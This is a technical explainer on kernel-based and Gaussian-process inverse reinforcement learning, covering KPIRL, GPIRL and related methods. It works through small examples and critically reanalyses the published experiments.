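The reward would have been different if the search had started elsewhere. If it starts from "stay in cell 1" alone, the first reward it finds is (−7.4, 0.4, 7.4, 4.9, 1.1), and the best policy for that reward also matches the expert immediately. Neither this reward nor the one found from the mixture looks much like the true reward. Both are highest in cell 3 and would lead an agent there from any cell, but they differ in cell 5. The reward found from the mixture makes cell 5 as bad as cell 1, because the mixture spent a lot of time in both, while the new one makes cell 5 much better than cell 1.

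### What the guarantee covers

When KPIRL stops, the mixture is within kernel distance ε of the expert. If the expert is optimal for some reward of norm at most 1, the bound on the value gap implies that the mixture is within ε of optimal for that reward.

Rucker and colleagues require a positive semi-definite kernel and finitely many distinct feature vectors, though there can be any number of states. The expert's true reward must be a kernel sum over those feature vectors with norm at most 1. If its norm is 10, the possible loss is 10ε. The expert must also be optimal for that reward, since otherwise the mixture only does about as well as an imperfect expert. The learner must solve the forward problem at every step and have a good estimate of dₑ. With few demonstrations, the mixture can match the estimate perfectly and still differ from the expert's actual visits.

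The number of steps is also finite, because Abbeel and Ng's limit also holds with N in place of the number of features. For a kernel with k(s, s) = 1, such as the Gaussian, the algebra above gives a limit that doesn't depend on N. Each step lowers the squared distance by ⟨a, δ⟩² / ⟨a, a⟩, which is at least ⟨δ, δ⟩² / ⟨a, a⟩. Embeddings of discounted visits have norm at most 1/(1 − γ), so ⟨a, a⟩ is at most 4/(1 − γ)². The squared distance after n steps is therefore at most 4/((1 − γ)²n), and the algorithm stops within about 4/((1 − γ)²ε²) steps. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 400 steps. This is a worst case, and the corridor example took only one step, but every step requires solving a forward problem.

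The guarantee applies to the value of the mixture. It does not imply that any of the rewards generated along the way is correct, or even that optimizing one of them would reproduce the expert's behaviour.

Suppose the true reward in the corridor is 0.729 in cell 1, 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. Staying in cell 1 is worth 10 × 0.729 = 7.29, and walking to cell 5 is worth 0.729 + 6.561 = 7.29, so both policies are optimal. The expert tosses a coin at the start of each trajectory to choose between them. If KPIRL starts from "stay in cell 1", the difference between the expert's visits and this policy's visits gives the reward (−4.2, −1.9, 0.7, 2.6, 3.6), whose best policy walks to cell 5. A step size of ½ then gives a mixture that matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops.

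The guarantee holds exactly here, since the mixture earns 7.29. But the learned reward makes cell 1 the worst in the corridor, even though half of the expert's trajectories never leave it. Neither policy alone is close to the expert, as each has a kernel distance of 5.55 from it.

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes Abbeel and Ng's method as minimising the worst-case loss in value compared with the expert. This description also helps explain KPIRL's rewards. Each reward is a worst case for the current mixture, so it can expose a flaw in the mixture even if the expert is unlikely to have that reward.

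### Picking one reward

Coaching a person requires a single reward, and the last one is a poor choice. The norm of R is √(δᵀKδ), the current kernel distance, so the reward shrinks to zero as the mixture approaches the expert. If the match is exact, the next reward is zero. Scaling the reward up doesn't solve this, because once the mixture nearly matches the expert, much of the remaining difference may come from errors in the estimated visits, and scaling magnifies those errors too.

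In the 2021 paper, Rucker and colleagues chose, from all the rewards in a run, the one whose best policy had feature expectations closest to the expert's. *Reward Shaping For Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rucker, Watson and colleagues, 2020), a retitled version of the same paper last revised in December 2022, builds this choice into the algorithm. The revised KPIRL runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the reward whose best policy has the smallest kernel distance to the expert. Rucker and colleagues say that KPIRL may not find a reward that produces expert-like behaviour, because Abbeel and Ng designed the original method to produce a mixture.

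This rule is sensible because it tests each reward by the behaviour it produces on its own, but its usefulness depends on the kernel. Rucker and colleagues recommend a characteristic kernel, meaning one that gives a distance of zero only if the two sets of visits are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. With the linear kernel on cell number, which is not characteristic, the mixture in the corridor example would count as a perfect match.

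Even with a characteristic kernel, the rule compares behaviour only in the environment where the expert demonstrated. The two rewards that the corridor example produced from different starting points both get a perfect score of zero, so the rule cannot distinguish them. If someone blocked off cells 1 to 3, an agent in cell 5 would move to cell 4 under either reward, but the value of that move would differ. In a larger environment, where an agent has to weigh such differences against each other, the two rewards could lead to different behaviour.

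### Two close relatives

Rucker and colleagues describe KPIRL as very similar to an earlier algorithm from *Gaussian Processes in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Qian and Zhu, 2010). The main difference is that the earlier algorithm keeps the support vector machine step, which KPIRL replaces with projection.

With a kernel, the support vector machine step is equivalent to finding the mixture of all policies so far that is closest to the expert. As in projection, the best reward is proportional to the difference between the expert and the mixture. The support vector machine step can adjust the weight of every earlier policy, but this requires solving an optimisation problem that grows with each iteration. Projection is limited to mixtures of the current d̄ and the newest policy, so the closest one can be computed with a single formula. Each projection step therefore takes less computation,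 although for the same list of policies, the support vector machine's mixture is at least as close to the expert.

KPIRL differs in a more important way from *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (Kim and Park, 2018), which aims to learn a policy and doesn't need a reusable reward. That paper also adds a kernel to a classical algorithm, and it shows that imitation then becomes a problem of matching distributions, in which the learner tries to make its visits to state-action pairs match the expert's.

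KPIRL finds the best policy for each reward before computing the next reward. According to Rucker and colleagues, Kim and Park's learner instead improves its policy slightly, with one policy gradient update, and then computes a new reward from the new visits, so the reward changes throughout training. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) notes the same alternation in generative adversarial imitation learning, where a neural network learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Kim and Park's version replaces the network with the maximum mean discrepancy, which has a closed formula.

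If training succeeds, the policy's visits match the expert's and the witness function is zero everywhere, so the learner has a good policy but no reward to transfer to a new environment. An agent that only has to repeat a task in the same environment doesn't need a transferable reward, and the method avoids solving a full forward problem at each step. Kim and Park report that it works on a range of high-dimensional control tasks and performs well with few demonstrations. But Rucker and colleagues couldn't use it because they needed a fixed reward to show to people.

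Matching with a fixed kernel can also make learning slow. With a length scale of 0.3, cells 4 and 5 both have almost no similarity to cell 3. If the expert stays in cell 3, moving from cell 5 to cell 4 hardly reduces the maximum mean discrepancy, even though it brings the learner closer to the expert. *Variational Adversarial Kernel Learned Imitation Learning* (Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues) addresses the general problem that a distance may not provide a useful signal for improving the policy. It keeps the maximum mean discrepancy but learns the kernel during training.

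### Coaching people with a learned reward

Rucker and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward learned from one person could improve another person's performance. In their game, for 15 seconds, targets appear at random places on the screen at an average rate of five per second, and each disappears after one second. Players touch them with the mouse cursor. The more filled in a target is, the more points it is worth, from 0 to 2.

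The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each played two games. In the first, every target was worth one point. In the second, the points came from a learned reward, except in a control group, where every target was again worth one point. Participants knew only that they should score as many points as possible. The researchers measured how many targets each participant touched in the second game, regardless of what the targets were worth.

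Rucker and colleagues chose two experts from 100 candidates, a high performer who had touched 64 and 58 targets in two games and a low performer who had touched 20 and 21. They included the low performer to check for placebo effects. If any visible change to the targets made people play better, rewards from both experts would raise scores. The researchers expected the low performer's rewards to lower them.

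The game shows how KPIRL's finite-feature condition can hold in a very large environment. A state includes the cursor's position, velocity and acceleration, and the position and age of every target on the screen. The features of a touch include only which third of the screen it happened in, horizontally and vertically, and the cursor's speed, direction and acceleration, each rounded to a few levels. This gives 3 × 3 × 8 × 8 × 6 = 3,456 combinations. The kernel was a Gaussian with a bandwidth of 0.6, modified so that not touching a target was equally dissimilar to every kind of touch.

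The other conditions were harder to meet. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms did not find good enough policies with the available computing power, so Rucker and colleagues wrote their own approximate method. It runs the current policy in the game, averages the rewards over a fixed number of subsequent steps, fits a regression to those averages and chooses the actions with the highest predicted averages. It beat three standard algorithms on this game when each had 15,000 interactions, but it doesn't solve the forward problem exactly.

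The assumption that the expert is optimal is also doubtful. A person may touch few targets because their hand is slow. KPIRL cannot represent this, so it has to fit a reward that makes the missed targets unattractive.

KPIRL starts from a random reward, so two runs on the same expert give different results. Rucker and colleagues kept two rewards from each expert and gave each reward a two-letter label. The first letter shows whether the expert was the high (H) or low (L) performer, and the second shows whether the reward's best policy touches many targets (H) or few (L). One feature is the discounted count of time steps in which the player touches nothing, so a lower value means more touches. It was 22.5 for the high performer and 24.9 for the low performer. For the best policies of the learned rewards, it was 18.9 (HH), 25.2 (HL), 19.4 (LH) and 25.5 (LL).

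The reward LH came from the low performer, yet its best policy touches more targets than the high performer did. The 2022 revision also lists kernel distances between each reward's best policy and its expert: 0.154 for HH, 0.071 for HL, 0.183 for LH and 0.017 for LL. The policies for HH and LH, the two rewards that favour many touches, therefore match their experts least closely. If HH or LH raises scores, imitation of the expert is not an obvious explanation.

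Before showing participants the rewards that KPIRL produced, Rucker and colleagues shifted each one so that touching nothing was worth zero, replaced negative values with zero, capped the highest 3% and smoothed changes over time to stop the display from flickering. They acknowledge that the clipped rewards no longer lead to policies that match the expert's feature expectations.

### What the experiments found

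Rucker and colleagues analysed 1,078 people in the first experiment, after excluding repeat participants, people without a mouse and poor recordings. The group that played with HH touched 35.1 targets on average, compared with 31.9 in the control group (one-sided rank test, p = 0.035 after adjustment for two tests). HL had no significant effect (p = 0.088), and neither of the low performer's rewards significantly lowered scores. But the researchers recruited each group at a different time, so assignment was not random.

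The second experiment assigned people at random and analysed 2,021 of them. The effect of HH did not recur: the HH group touched 33.4 targets, compared with 33.1 for the control group (p = 0.374). This time the LH group touched more targets than the control group, with 35.1 (p = 0.034). Rucker and colleagues did not adjust this p-value, reasoning that they had tested each of the four hypotheses only once. Multiplying it by four, a simple correction for running four tests, gives 0.136.

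They conclude that learned rewards can improve human performance. The scores from the first game, which everyone played before seeing any learned reward, make this hard to accept. The table shows how many more targets each group touched than the control group. It uses the averages and effects from the 2022 revision, which excludes a few more participants.

| Reward | Experiment 1, before | Experiment 1, after | Experiment 2, before | Experiment 2, after |
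|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | +3.0 | +3.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| HL | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| LH | −0.4 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| LL | −1.1 | −2.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In both cases where a reward significantly raised scores, the group already had a lead of almost the same size before the reward was introduced. HH was ahead by 3.0 in the first experiment and LH by 2.0 in the second. Rucker and colleagues tested for differences in the first game and found none that were significant across all five groups. But such a test can easily miss one group's lead of two or three targets, which is enough to produce these results. Luck matters in a 15-second game, so an early lead would not carry over completely, and the rewards may have helped slightly. The published comparisons of second-game scores cannot separate that benefit from the early lead.

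The revision combines the two experiments and reports an average effect of 0.94 targets for HH, with a standard error of 0.547 and p = 0.043. The average is right, but the standard error does not follow from those of the two experiments, 1.542 and 0.981. The usual formula for combining them gives 0.83, which makes p about 0.13, so the combined effect for HH is not significant either.

### Rewards as descriptions of behaviour

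Rucker and colleagues say they tend to think of rewards learned from people simply as information about behaviour. A second application of KPIRL uses rewards this way. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) tried to identify an opponent's strategy in a combat game from the reward the opponent appeared to pursue.

The researchers simulated 36 matches between two computer-controlled teams. The red team always attacked directly. The blue team attacked directly in 12 matches, went around the side in 13 and fell back in 11. For each match, KPIRL learned a reward from the blue team's movements, using a Gaussian kernel on six features, such as the distance to the nearest living opponent. As in the web game, the researchers kept the reward whose best policy was closest to the observed behaviour. To solve the forward problem, they moved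 one player through a recording of the match in which the other players did not react to it.

A classifier then predicted the blue team's strategy in each match after training on the other 35. It was right 72% of the time using the learned rewards and 61% of the time using the kernel embeddings of the observed visits, from which KPIRL had computed those rewards. Always guessing the most common strategy would have been right 36% of the time.

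One possible reason the reward is more informative than the data behind it is that it is the difference between the observed visits and those of a mixture of other policies in the same match. Subtracting the mixture could remove features that any player in that match would share, such as how far apart the teams started, and leave more of the effect of strategy. The starting distance still mattered, though. When Rucker and colleagues grouped the rewards by similarity, one group consisted of the seven matches in which the teams had started very close together, whatever the blue team's strategy. With only 36 matches, the gap between 72% and 61% is also just four correct predictions.

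## Gaussian process rewards

The reward that KPIRL returns depends on where its search started. A learner with a Gaussian process (GP) prior instead starts with a ranking of every possible reward, then revises it based on the expert's demonstrations. Levine and colleagues used this idea in Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL), which searches for the most probable reward and also learns the kernel from the demonstrations, including how much each feature matters. As far as Levine and colleagues knew in 2011, no earlier method combined a nonlinear reward with a probabilistic model of an imperfect expert.

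### The soft Bellman equations

To score a candidate reward, GPIRL needs the probability of each action the expert took. It uses the maximum entropy model, written one action at a time:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The sum in the first line runs over successor states, and the sum in the second runs over actions. These are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equations, V(s) is the largest of the Q-values. The log of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of that maximum, and with three actions it exceeds the maximum by at most log 3, or about 1.1. The learner solves the equations by starting from any guess for V and applying them repeatedly until the values stop changing. The expert then chooses action a in state s with probability

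P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

If one action's Q-value is 1 higher than another's, the expert is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The choice is nearly random when all actions have similar Q-values and nearly certain when one action's Q-value is much higher than the rest. Ramachandran and Amir's model has the same exponential form, but its Q-values assume that the expert acts optimally after the current action, and it has a separate parameter for the expert's skill. In GPIRL, the overall size of the reward represents that skill.

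The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over all observed state-action pairs. It is differentiable in the reward, so the learner can improve a candidate reward by following the gradient. If the reward in one state rises slightly, the log-probability of an observed action changes in proportion to the expected discounted visits to that state after the action, minus the average of those expected visits over all the actions the expert might have chosen.

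### The prior and the feature weights

Maximising this likelihood with a separate reward for each state would produce another lookup table, which does not carry over to a new environment. GPIRL instead stores the reward at a set of inducing points, which are positions in feature space. Write u for the list of rewards at these points, K for their kernel matrix, and C for the table of kernel values between every state and every inducing point. The GP's average prediction for the rewards at all states is

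r = C K⁻¹ u.

The kernel is a Gaussian with a separate weight for each feature:

k(x, y) = β exp( −½ Σⱼ λⱼ (xⱼ − yⱼ)² ).

Here β is the variance of the reward at any point, and λⱼ is the weight on feature j, equal to one over its squared length scale. If λⱼ is zero, two states that differ only in feature j must have the same reward. If λⱼ is large, two states that differ slightly in that feature can have very different rewards. Levine and colleagues call this an automatic relevance detection kernel, because fitting the weights shows which features the expert's reward depends on.

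GPIRL chooses the rewards u and the kernel parameters θ, which are β and the weights, by maximising a single objective:

log P(demonstrations | r) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(θ).

The first term measures how well the reward explains the expert's actions. The second is the RKHS norm penalty implied by the GP prior. The third contains |K|, the determinant of K, and was constant while the kernel was fixed. It is larger when the inducing points are strongly correlated, so it favours small feature weights and simple rewards. A feature's weight grows only if letting the reward vary with that feature explains the expert's actions well enough to offset the decrease in the third term. The last term is a prior on the kernel parameters.

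We fix the kernel at β = 1 and length scale 1 to see how the likelihood and the norm penalty trade off in the corridor. We assume that moving into a wall leaves the agent in place and that the expert's five observed actions are right, right, stay, stay, stay. The totals below are the negative log-likelihood plus the penalty, so lower is better.

| Reward | Probability of the five actions | Penalty | Total, one demonstration | Total, ten identical demonstrations |
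|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0.004 | 0 | 5.5 | 54.9 |
| Single bump, k(3, ·) | 0.028 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 36.2 |
| True reward | 0.060 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 30.2 |
| Five times the true reward | 0.895 | 52.5 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

After one demonstration, the smooth bump is the best of the four rewards. After ten, the evidence outweighs the penalty, and the true reward does better than the smooth bump. Under the true reward, the expert stays in cell 3 with a probability of only 0.58, because a reward of 1 is small in this model. Multiplying the reward by five raises this probability to 0.98 but also multiplies the penalty by 25.

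### The integral over rewards

The objective takes a shortcut. The inducing points do not fix the reward elsewhere with certainty. Given u and θ, the GP assigns a whole distribution to the rewards at the other states, and the probability of the demonstrations should be an average over it:

P(demonstrations | u, θ) = ∫ P(demonstrations | r) P(r | u, θ) dr.

In ordinary GP regression, both factors are Gaussian and the integral has a closed form. In IRL, the first factor depends on r through the solution of the soft Bellman equations, so the integral has no closed form. It also has one dimension per state, and evaluating the integrand at a single point requires solving the forward problem.

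Levine and colleagues assume that P(r | u, θ) has zero variance, so r equals its mean, C K⁻¹ u. This removes the integral, leaving only the likelihood evaluated at that r. The approximation, called the deterministic training conditional, is standard in large-scale GP regression. In lecture slides, Oh traces it to a 2003 paper on speeding up regression. Levine and colleagues consider it especially suitable for IRL because the most likely reward for a new environment would take the same form as this mean.

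The approximation discards the uncertainty about every state that is not an inducing point. Suppose the inducing points in the corridor are cells 1, 2 and 3, which the expert visits, and their rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With length scale 1, the GP predicts a reward of 0.91 in cell 4 with a standard deviation of 0.72, and 0.23 in cell 5 with a standard deviation of 0.99. GPIRL keeps only the predicted means, 0.91 and 0.23. Yet a reward of 1.1 in cell 5 is within one standard deviation of the prediction, and it would stop an agent that starts there from ever leaving.

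GPIRL also returns a single best u, with no measure of how well the demonstrations determine it. Making every state an inducing point would not provide that measure, since GPIRL would still return only one number per state.

This matters most for transfer, because a new environment may contain combinations of features far from any inducing point. The GP's mean returns to zero for these combinations, so a planner that uses only the mean cannot distinguish a state whose reward is known to be zero from one the demonstrations gave no information about. Levine and colleagues suggest that future work could use the missing variance to let an agent avoid states with uncertain rewards or ask the expert for demonstrations there.

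### How the kernel can collapse

Learning u and the kernel together creates a problem that ordinary regression does not have. If all the feature weights shrink towards zero, the inducing points become indistinguishable, K becomes singular and −½ log|K| goes to infinity. The term ½uᵀK⁻¹u could prevent this, but u is also learned and can shrink towards zero fast enough to keep that term finite. The objective can therefore grow without limit while the reward vanishes and the expert's actions become no more probable than random ones. Letting β go to zero has the same effect. In regression, as Levine and colleagues explain in a poster on the method, the observed outputs are fixed and noisy, so the model cannot shrink them to suit the kernel.

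One of GPIRL's two safeguards is to assume a little noise in the positions of the inducing points, which multiplies the kernel between any two different points by exp(−σ² Σ λⱼ). Two different inducing points are then always less similar to each other than a point is to itself, unless every weight λⱼ is zero. Levine and colleagues found that learning the noise level made little difference, and fixed 2σ² at 0.01.

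The prior on the kernel parameters handles the remaining cases by including the term −½ tr(K⁻²), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This term becomes very negative when one inducing point's reward is almost determined by the others. With two inducing points of similarity 0.99 and β = 1, the determinant term adds only 2.0 to the objective, while the new term subtracts 5,000. As the similarity approaches 1, the penalty grows far faster than the gain, so collapse no longer increases the objective.

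A further term, −Σ log(λⱼ + 1), pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Levine and colleagues chose it because it worked best among several penalties. The 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* describes a similar method that fits the kernel of a GP reward by maximum likelihood with an ℓ₁ penalty.

### Inducing points and computing cost

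The complete procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the inducing points and starting values for u and θ.
2. Build K and C, and compute the reward r = C K⁻¹ u at every state.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations for r and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations.
4. Add the GP terms and the prior on θ, and compute the gradient of the total.
5. Update u and θ together with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and return to step 2 until the objective stops improving.

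To use the result in a new environment, the learner computes the kernel values between the new states and the old inducing points, applies the formula in step 2 and solves the forward problem once. The new environment must have the same features, but it can have any number of states.

With m inducing points and d features, building K takes time proportional to dm², and inverting it takes time proportional to m³. The learner repeats both at every iteration because the kernel changes. Building C takes time proportional to the number of states. A 32-by-32 grid has 1,024 states, so inverting K would take about a billion operations if every state were an inducing point, and about a million with 100 inducing points. These figures cover only the GP. Step 3 also solves a forward problem at every iteration, and inducing points don't reduce the time that takes.

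In principle, the number of inducing points needed depends on how complicated the reward is. Levine and colleagues note that two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. But the learner doesn't know the regions in advance. Their implementation uses the features of all the states in the demonstrations as inducing points, then adds random states to reach a chosen total. They describe this choice as a heuristic that worked well.

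### Rewards with sharp steps

Real rewards often change abruptly. For example, a driver may be penalized for speeding within two car lengths of a police car but not farther away. GPIRL's standard kernel is stationary, meaning the similarity of two states depends only on the difference between their features, so each feature has one length scale over its whole range.

Suppose the reward is 1 within three cells of an object and 0 beyond that, and distances range up to 30 cells. The drop from 1 to 0 between distances 3 and 4 requires a length scale of around 1 or less. At that scale, distances 6 and 10 have a similarity of 0.0003, so what the learner infers about the reward at one has almost no effect on its estimate at the other, even though both lie on the same flat stretch. A length scale of 10 would connect them but would also smooth out the step.

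Levine and colleagues' solution is to warp each feature before applying the kernel, replacing x with

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ)).

This S-shaped curve stretches the region around its centre m and compresses everything else. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, distances 2 and 4 become 0.007 and 0.993, which span nearly the full range of warped values. Distances 6 and 10 both become 1 to six decimal places, so the kernel treats them as the same point. This lets the learner represent a sharp step with a smooth kernel and apply evidence from anywhere in a compressed region to the whole region. GPIRL learns m and ℓ for each feature along with its other parameters. The method is more flexible than fitting an S-shaped reward because the reward can still take any smooth shape in the stretched region.

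GPIRL can already get stuck in local optima when it learns the feature weights, and warping makes this worse. Suppose the step is at 3 but the learner has placed the curve's centre at 6, with ℓ = 0.2. Distances 2 and 4 both become almost exactly 0, and moving the centre slightly barely changes either value, so the gradient is too small to guide the centre towards 3. Levine and colleagues had to run the optimisation from several random starting points to find a good solution consistently.

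Each feature also has only one curve, so a reward that changes abruptly at two different distances from the same object would need a different warp.

### Object worlds and highways

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on the object world, a grid scattered with objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. In each cell the agent can stay or step in one of four directions, and 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The reward is positive in cells within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. All inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors.

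The learner's features are the distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. Levine and colleagues also tried a discrete version, with a yes-or-no feature for every whole-number distance up to the width of the grid. On a 32 by 32 grid with two colours, this gives 4 continuous features or 128 discrete ones. GPIRL used the warped kernel for the continuous features. The reward changes at a single distance for each relevant colour, and one curve per feature can capture that change.

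The main comparisons were with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method, with and without a penalty that favours few features, and with FIRL. FIRL is an earlier method by Levine and colleagues that builds new features from logical combinations of discrete ones. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm and several other margin-based methods did consistently worse than these. Each test used 8 random environments and measured the expected value difference, with and without transfer.

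With 16 or more demonstrations of 8 steps each, GPIRL's rewards performed as well as the true reward. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 steps, while the grid has 1,024 cells. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL maintained this performance as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. The other methods improved with more data but still performed worse than GPIRL.

The comparison with maximum entropy is more informative than the one with FIRL, because GPIRL and the maximum entropy method both assume the stochastic policy that the simulated expert followed and differ mainly in the form of the reward. FIRL assumes an optimal expert, and it learned an overly complex reward under which the expert's random errors would have been deliberate. Its poor results could therefore come from its expert model rather than its features. Object worlds are still used as a benchmark. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse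 Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses one to test a method that sorts demonstrators into groups with different rewards.

The other test was a simulated three-lane highway on which all other vehicles move at the same speed. The agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. Its reward favours driving fast but penalises the agent for going more than twice the speed of traffic when it is within two car lengths of a police vehicle. No weighted sum of speed and distance can express this, because the penalty for speed depends on where the police are.

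With simulated demonstrations and discrete features, GPIRL was modestly better than the other methods on the highway where the expert had driven and much better on new highways. The other methods had found rewards that produced reasonable driving on the original road but used the wrong features. With continuous features, the linear methods struggled even on the original road.

People also gave sets of 2 to 16 demonstrations of the same task. GPIRL again came closer to the intended behaviour than the other methods, and did about as well as it had with simulated demonstrations. Levine and colleagues conclude that their model of an imperfect expert reasonably describes human error. The evidence is limited, because the people were following a simple policy that the researchers had specified, which is also how the researchers knew the true reward.

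Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. They expect the maximum entropy method to do about as well as GPIRL when the reward is linear in the available features. The experiments therefore show how much a kernel helps when the available features are the right ones but the reward combines them nonlinearly.

### Other models of the expert

Several other methods also use a GP reward but relate it to behaviour differently. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, model the expert through comparisons between actions. Their method is also called GPIRL, though it is a different algorithm. For each state in the demonstrations, they draw a preference graph with the actions the expert chose on top and all the others below. Each arrow from an upper action a to a lower action b has probability

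Φ( (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the expert's judgement. Two actions that the expert chose in the same state count as equally good, and the model penalises the squared difference between their Q-values.

Qiao and Beling compute the Q-values assuming that the expert's observed policy continues after the current action. The Q-values are then linear in the reward, and for a fixed kernel, finding the most probable reward is a convex problem, so any local optimum is global. Levine and colleagues' method lacks this guarantee when it learns the kernel. But Qiao and Beling's method assumes the observed actions are the best ones instead of working out the best policy for each candidate reward.

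To test how well the rewards generalise, Qiao and Beling learned them from a few trajectories on small grids with obstacles. They then solved 1,000 new grid problems with each reward and counted how often the agent reached the expert's goal. Their method succeeded more often than Ng and Russell's linear method, especially with few observations, and its success rate varied less. This test is lenient, because an agent that takes a long detour still succeeds.

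Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, change the likelihood so that GP rewards can be used with continuous states and actions, where solving the soft Bellman equations is impractical. They look only at how the total reward changes when the expert's path changes slightly. Let g be the gradient of the total reward with respect to the expert's actions, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Approximating the total reward by a quadratic around the path gives

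log P(actions) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (n/2) log 2π,

where n is the number of action variables. With a single action and a quadratic reward, this is exactly a normal distribution centred on the best action. In general, the likelihood is high if the path lies near a peak of the total reward and the peak is steep.

The expert therefore only has to be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve the path. A driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route satisfies this condition. Levine and Koltun tested their method on a navigation task in which the reward had a peak surrounded by four pits, repeating each test eight times. Their method converged to the correct behaviour from paths that were only locally optimal, while the maximum entropy method did not, however many examples it received.

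On this task, a linear version of Levine and Koltun's method needed fewer examples than the GP version, because its 25 features suited the reward. On a simulated two-joint robot arm, they provided only the position of the arm's tip. The reward was not linear in that position, and only the GP version learned it. Both versions require deterministic dynamics and differentiable features, so the method is a poor choice for discontinuous features. If the expert is globally optimal, the method does not use that fact.

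*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2016) adds demonstrations of what not to do. Experts avoid bad states, so their demonstrations contain little information about how bad those states are. Each demonstrator has a proficiency l between −1 and +1, and the usual kernel between two demonstrators' rewards is multiplied by cos(π|l − l′|/2). This factor is 1 for two full experts. It is −1 for an expert and a demonstrator with proficiency −1, so the second demonstrator pursues the exact opposite of the expert's reward. It is 0 for an expert and a demonstrator with proficiency 0, whose demonstrations provide no information about the expert's reward.

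Lee and colleagues compared their method with Levine and colleagues' GPIRL on 32 by 32 object worlds with two colours, averaging over eight runs. The table shows the expected value difference for the same total number of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | 10 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL, all positive | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 30% negative | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
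| 50% negative | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

When 30% of the demonstrations were negative, 160 demonstrations gave a better result than GPIRL got from 320 positive ones. But when 50% were negative, the results rose and fell as the data increased and were sometimes worse than GPIRL's, which suggests that eight runs are too few to settle differences of this size. All of these numbers are tiny compared with the maximum entropy method's, which was never below 13.5, so the nonlinear reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The negative demonstrations came from a simulated agent that sought out the worst outcomes, whereas an ordinary failed attempt may contain some good behaviour, as Lee and colleagues note.

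### Stacking Gaussian processes

Learned feature weights can stretch or ignore a feature, but states with nearly identical features still receive similar rewards. The binary world tests a case where this assumption fails. Every cell of a grid is red or blue, and the features of a cell are the nine colours in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. Changing one colour can therefore turn the best reward into the worst, while two blocks that differ in eight of nine colours can both have a reward of 1. All nine features matter equally, so the weights should not ignore any of them.

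*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) adds another layer of GPs. The first layer maps the original features to new ones, and a GP on the new features gives the reward. If the first layer places all the blocks with four blue cells close together, the second needs only a simple function. The learner fits both layers at once by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the demonstrations, because the exact probability is again an intractable integral.

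Jin and colleagues compared this method with GPIRL and several linear methods on binary worlds, using Levine and colleagues' published code for GPIRL. Both GP methods did well where the expert had demonstrated, but in new worlds the stacked version had a much smaller expected value difference than GPIRL. The linear methods did poorly throughout. A plot of the stacked version's new features showed the states grouped by reward, although they had been thoroughly mixed in the original features.

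The extra layer does not bring back the uncertainty about the reward. Jin and colleagues keep a distribution over part of the first layer, which helps prevent overfitting, but they set the variance of the reward to zero, as GPIRL does. They also use single estimates when predicting rewards in a new world, because the full calculation takes too much computation.

### Keeping the uncertainty

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps a distribution over rewards, but models the optimal Q-values rather than placing a GP on the reward. Its method, QVIRL, learns a joint Gaussian distribution over these Q-values, which becomes a GP when the states are continuous. A neural network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a list of new features, and a Gaussian kernel on those features gives the correlations between Q-values.

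Working with Q-values avoids the integral that GPIRL could not compute. The probability of an observed action depends directly on the Q-values in that state, and a simple formula approximates its average over their distribution. The more uncertain the gap between two Q-values, the closer the formula brings the two actions to being equally likely. The reward follows in one step from

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E( max Q(s′, a′) ),

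without a forward problem. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian, so Bajgar and colleagues approximate it by one that is.

A test of QVIRL's uncertainty estimates used 100 random 8 by 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. Accurate 90% intervals should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90.1% of states, compared with 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier method that keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-values. The true reward for each state was a random number, so the test does not show how accurate the intervals are when a kernel has to generalise from one state to another.

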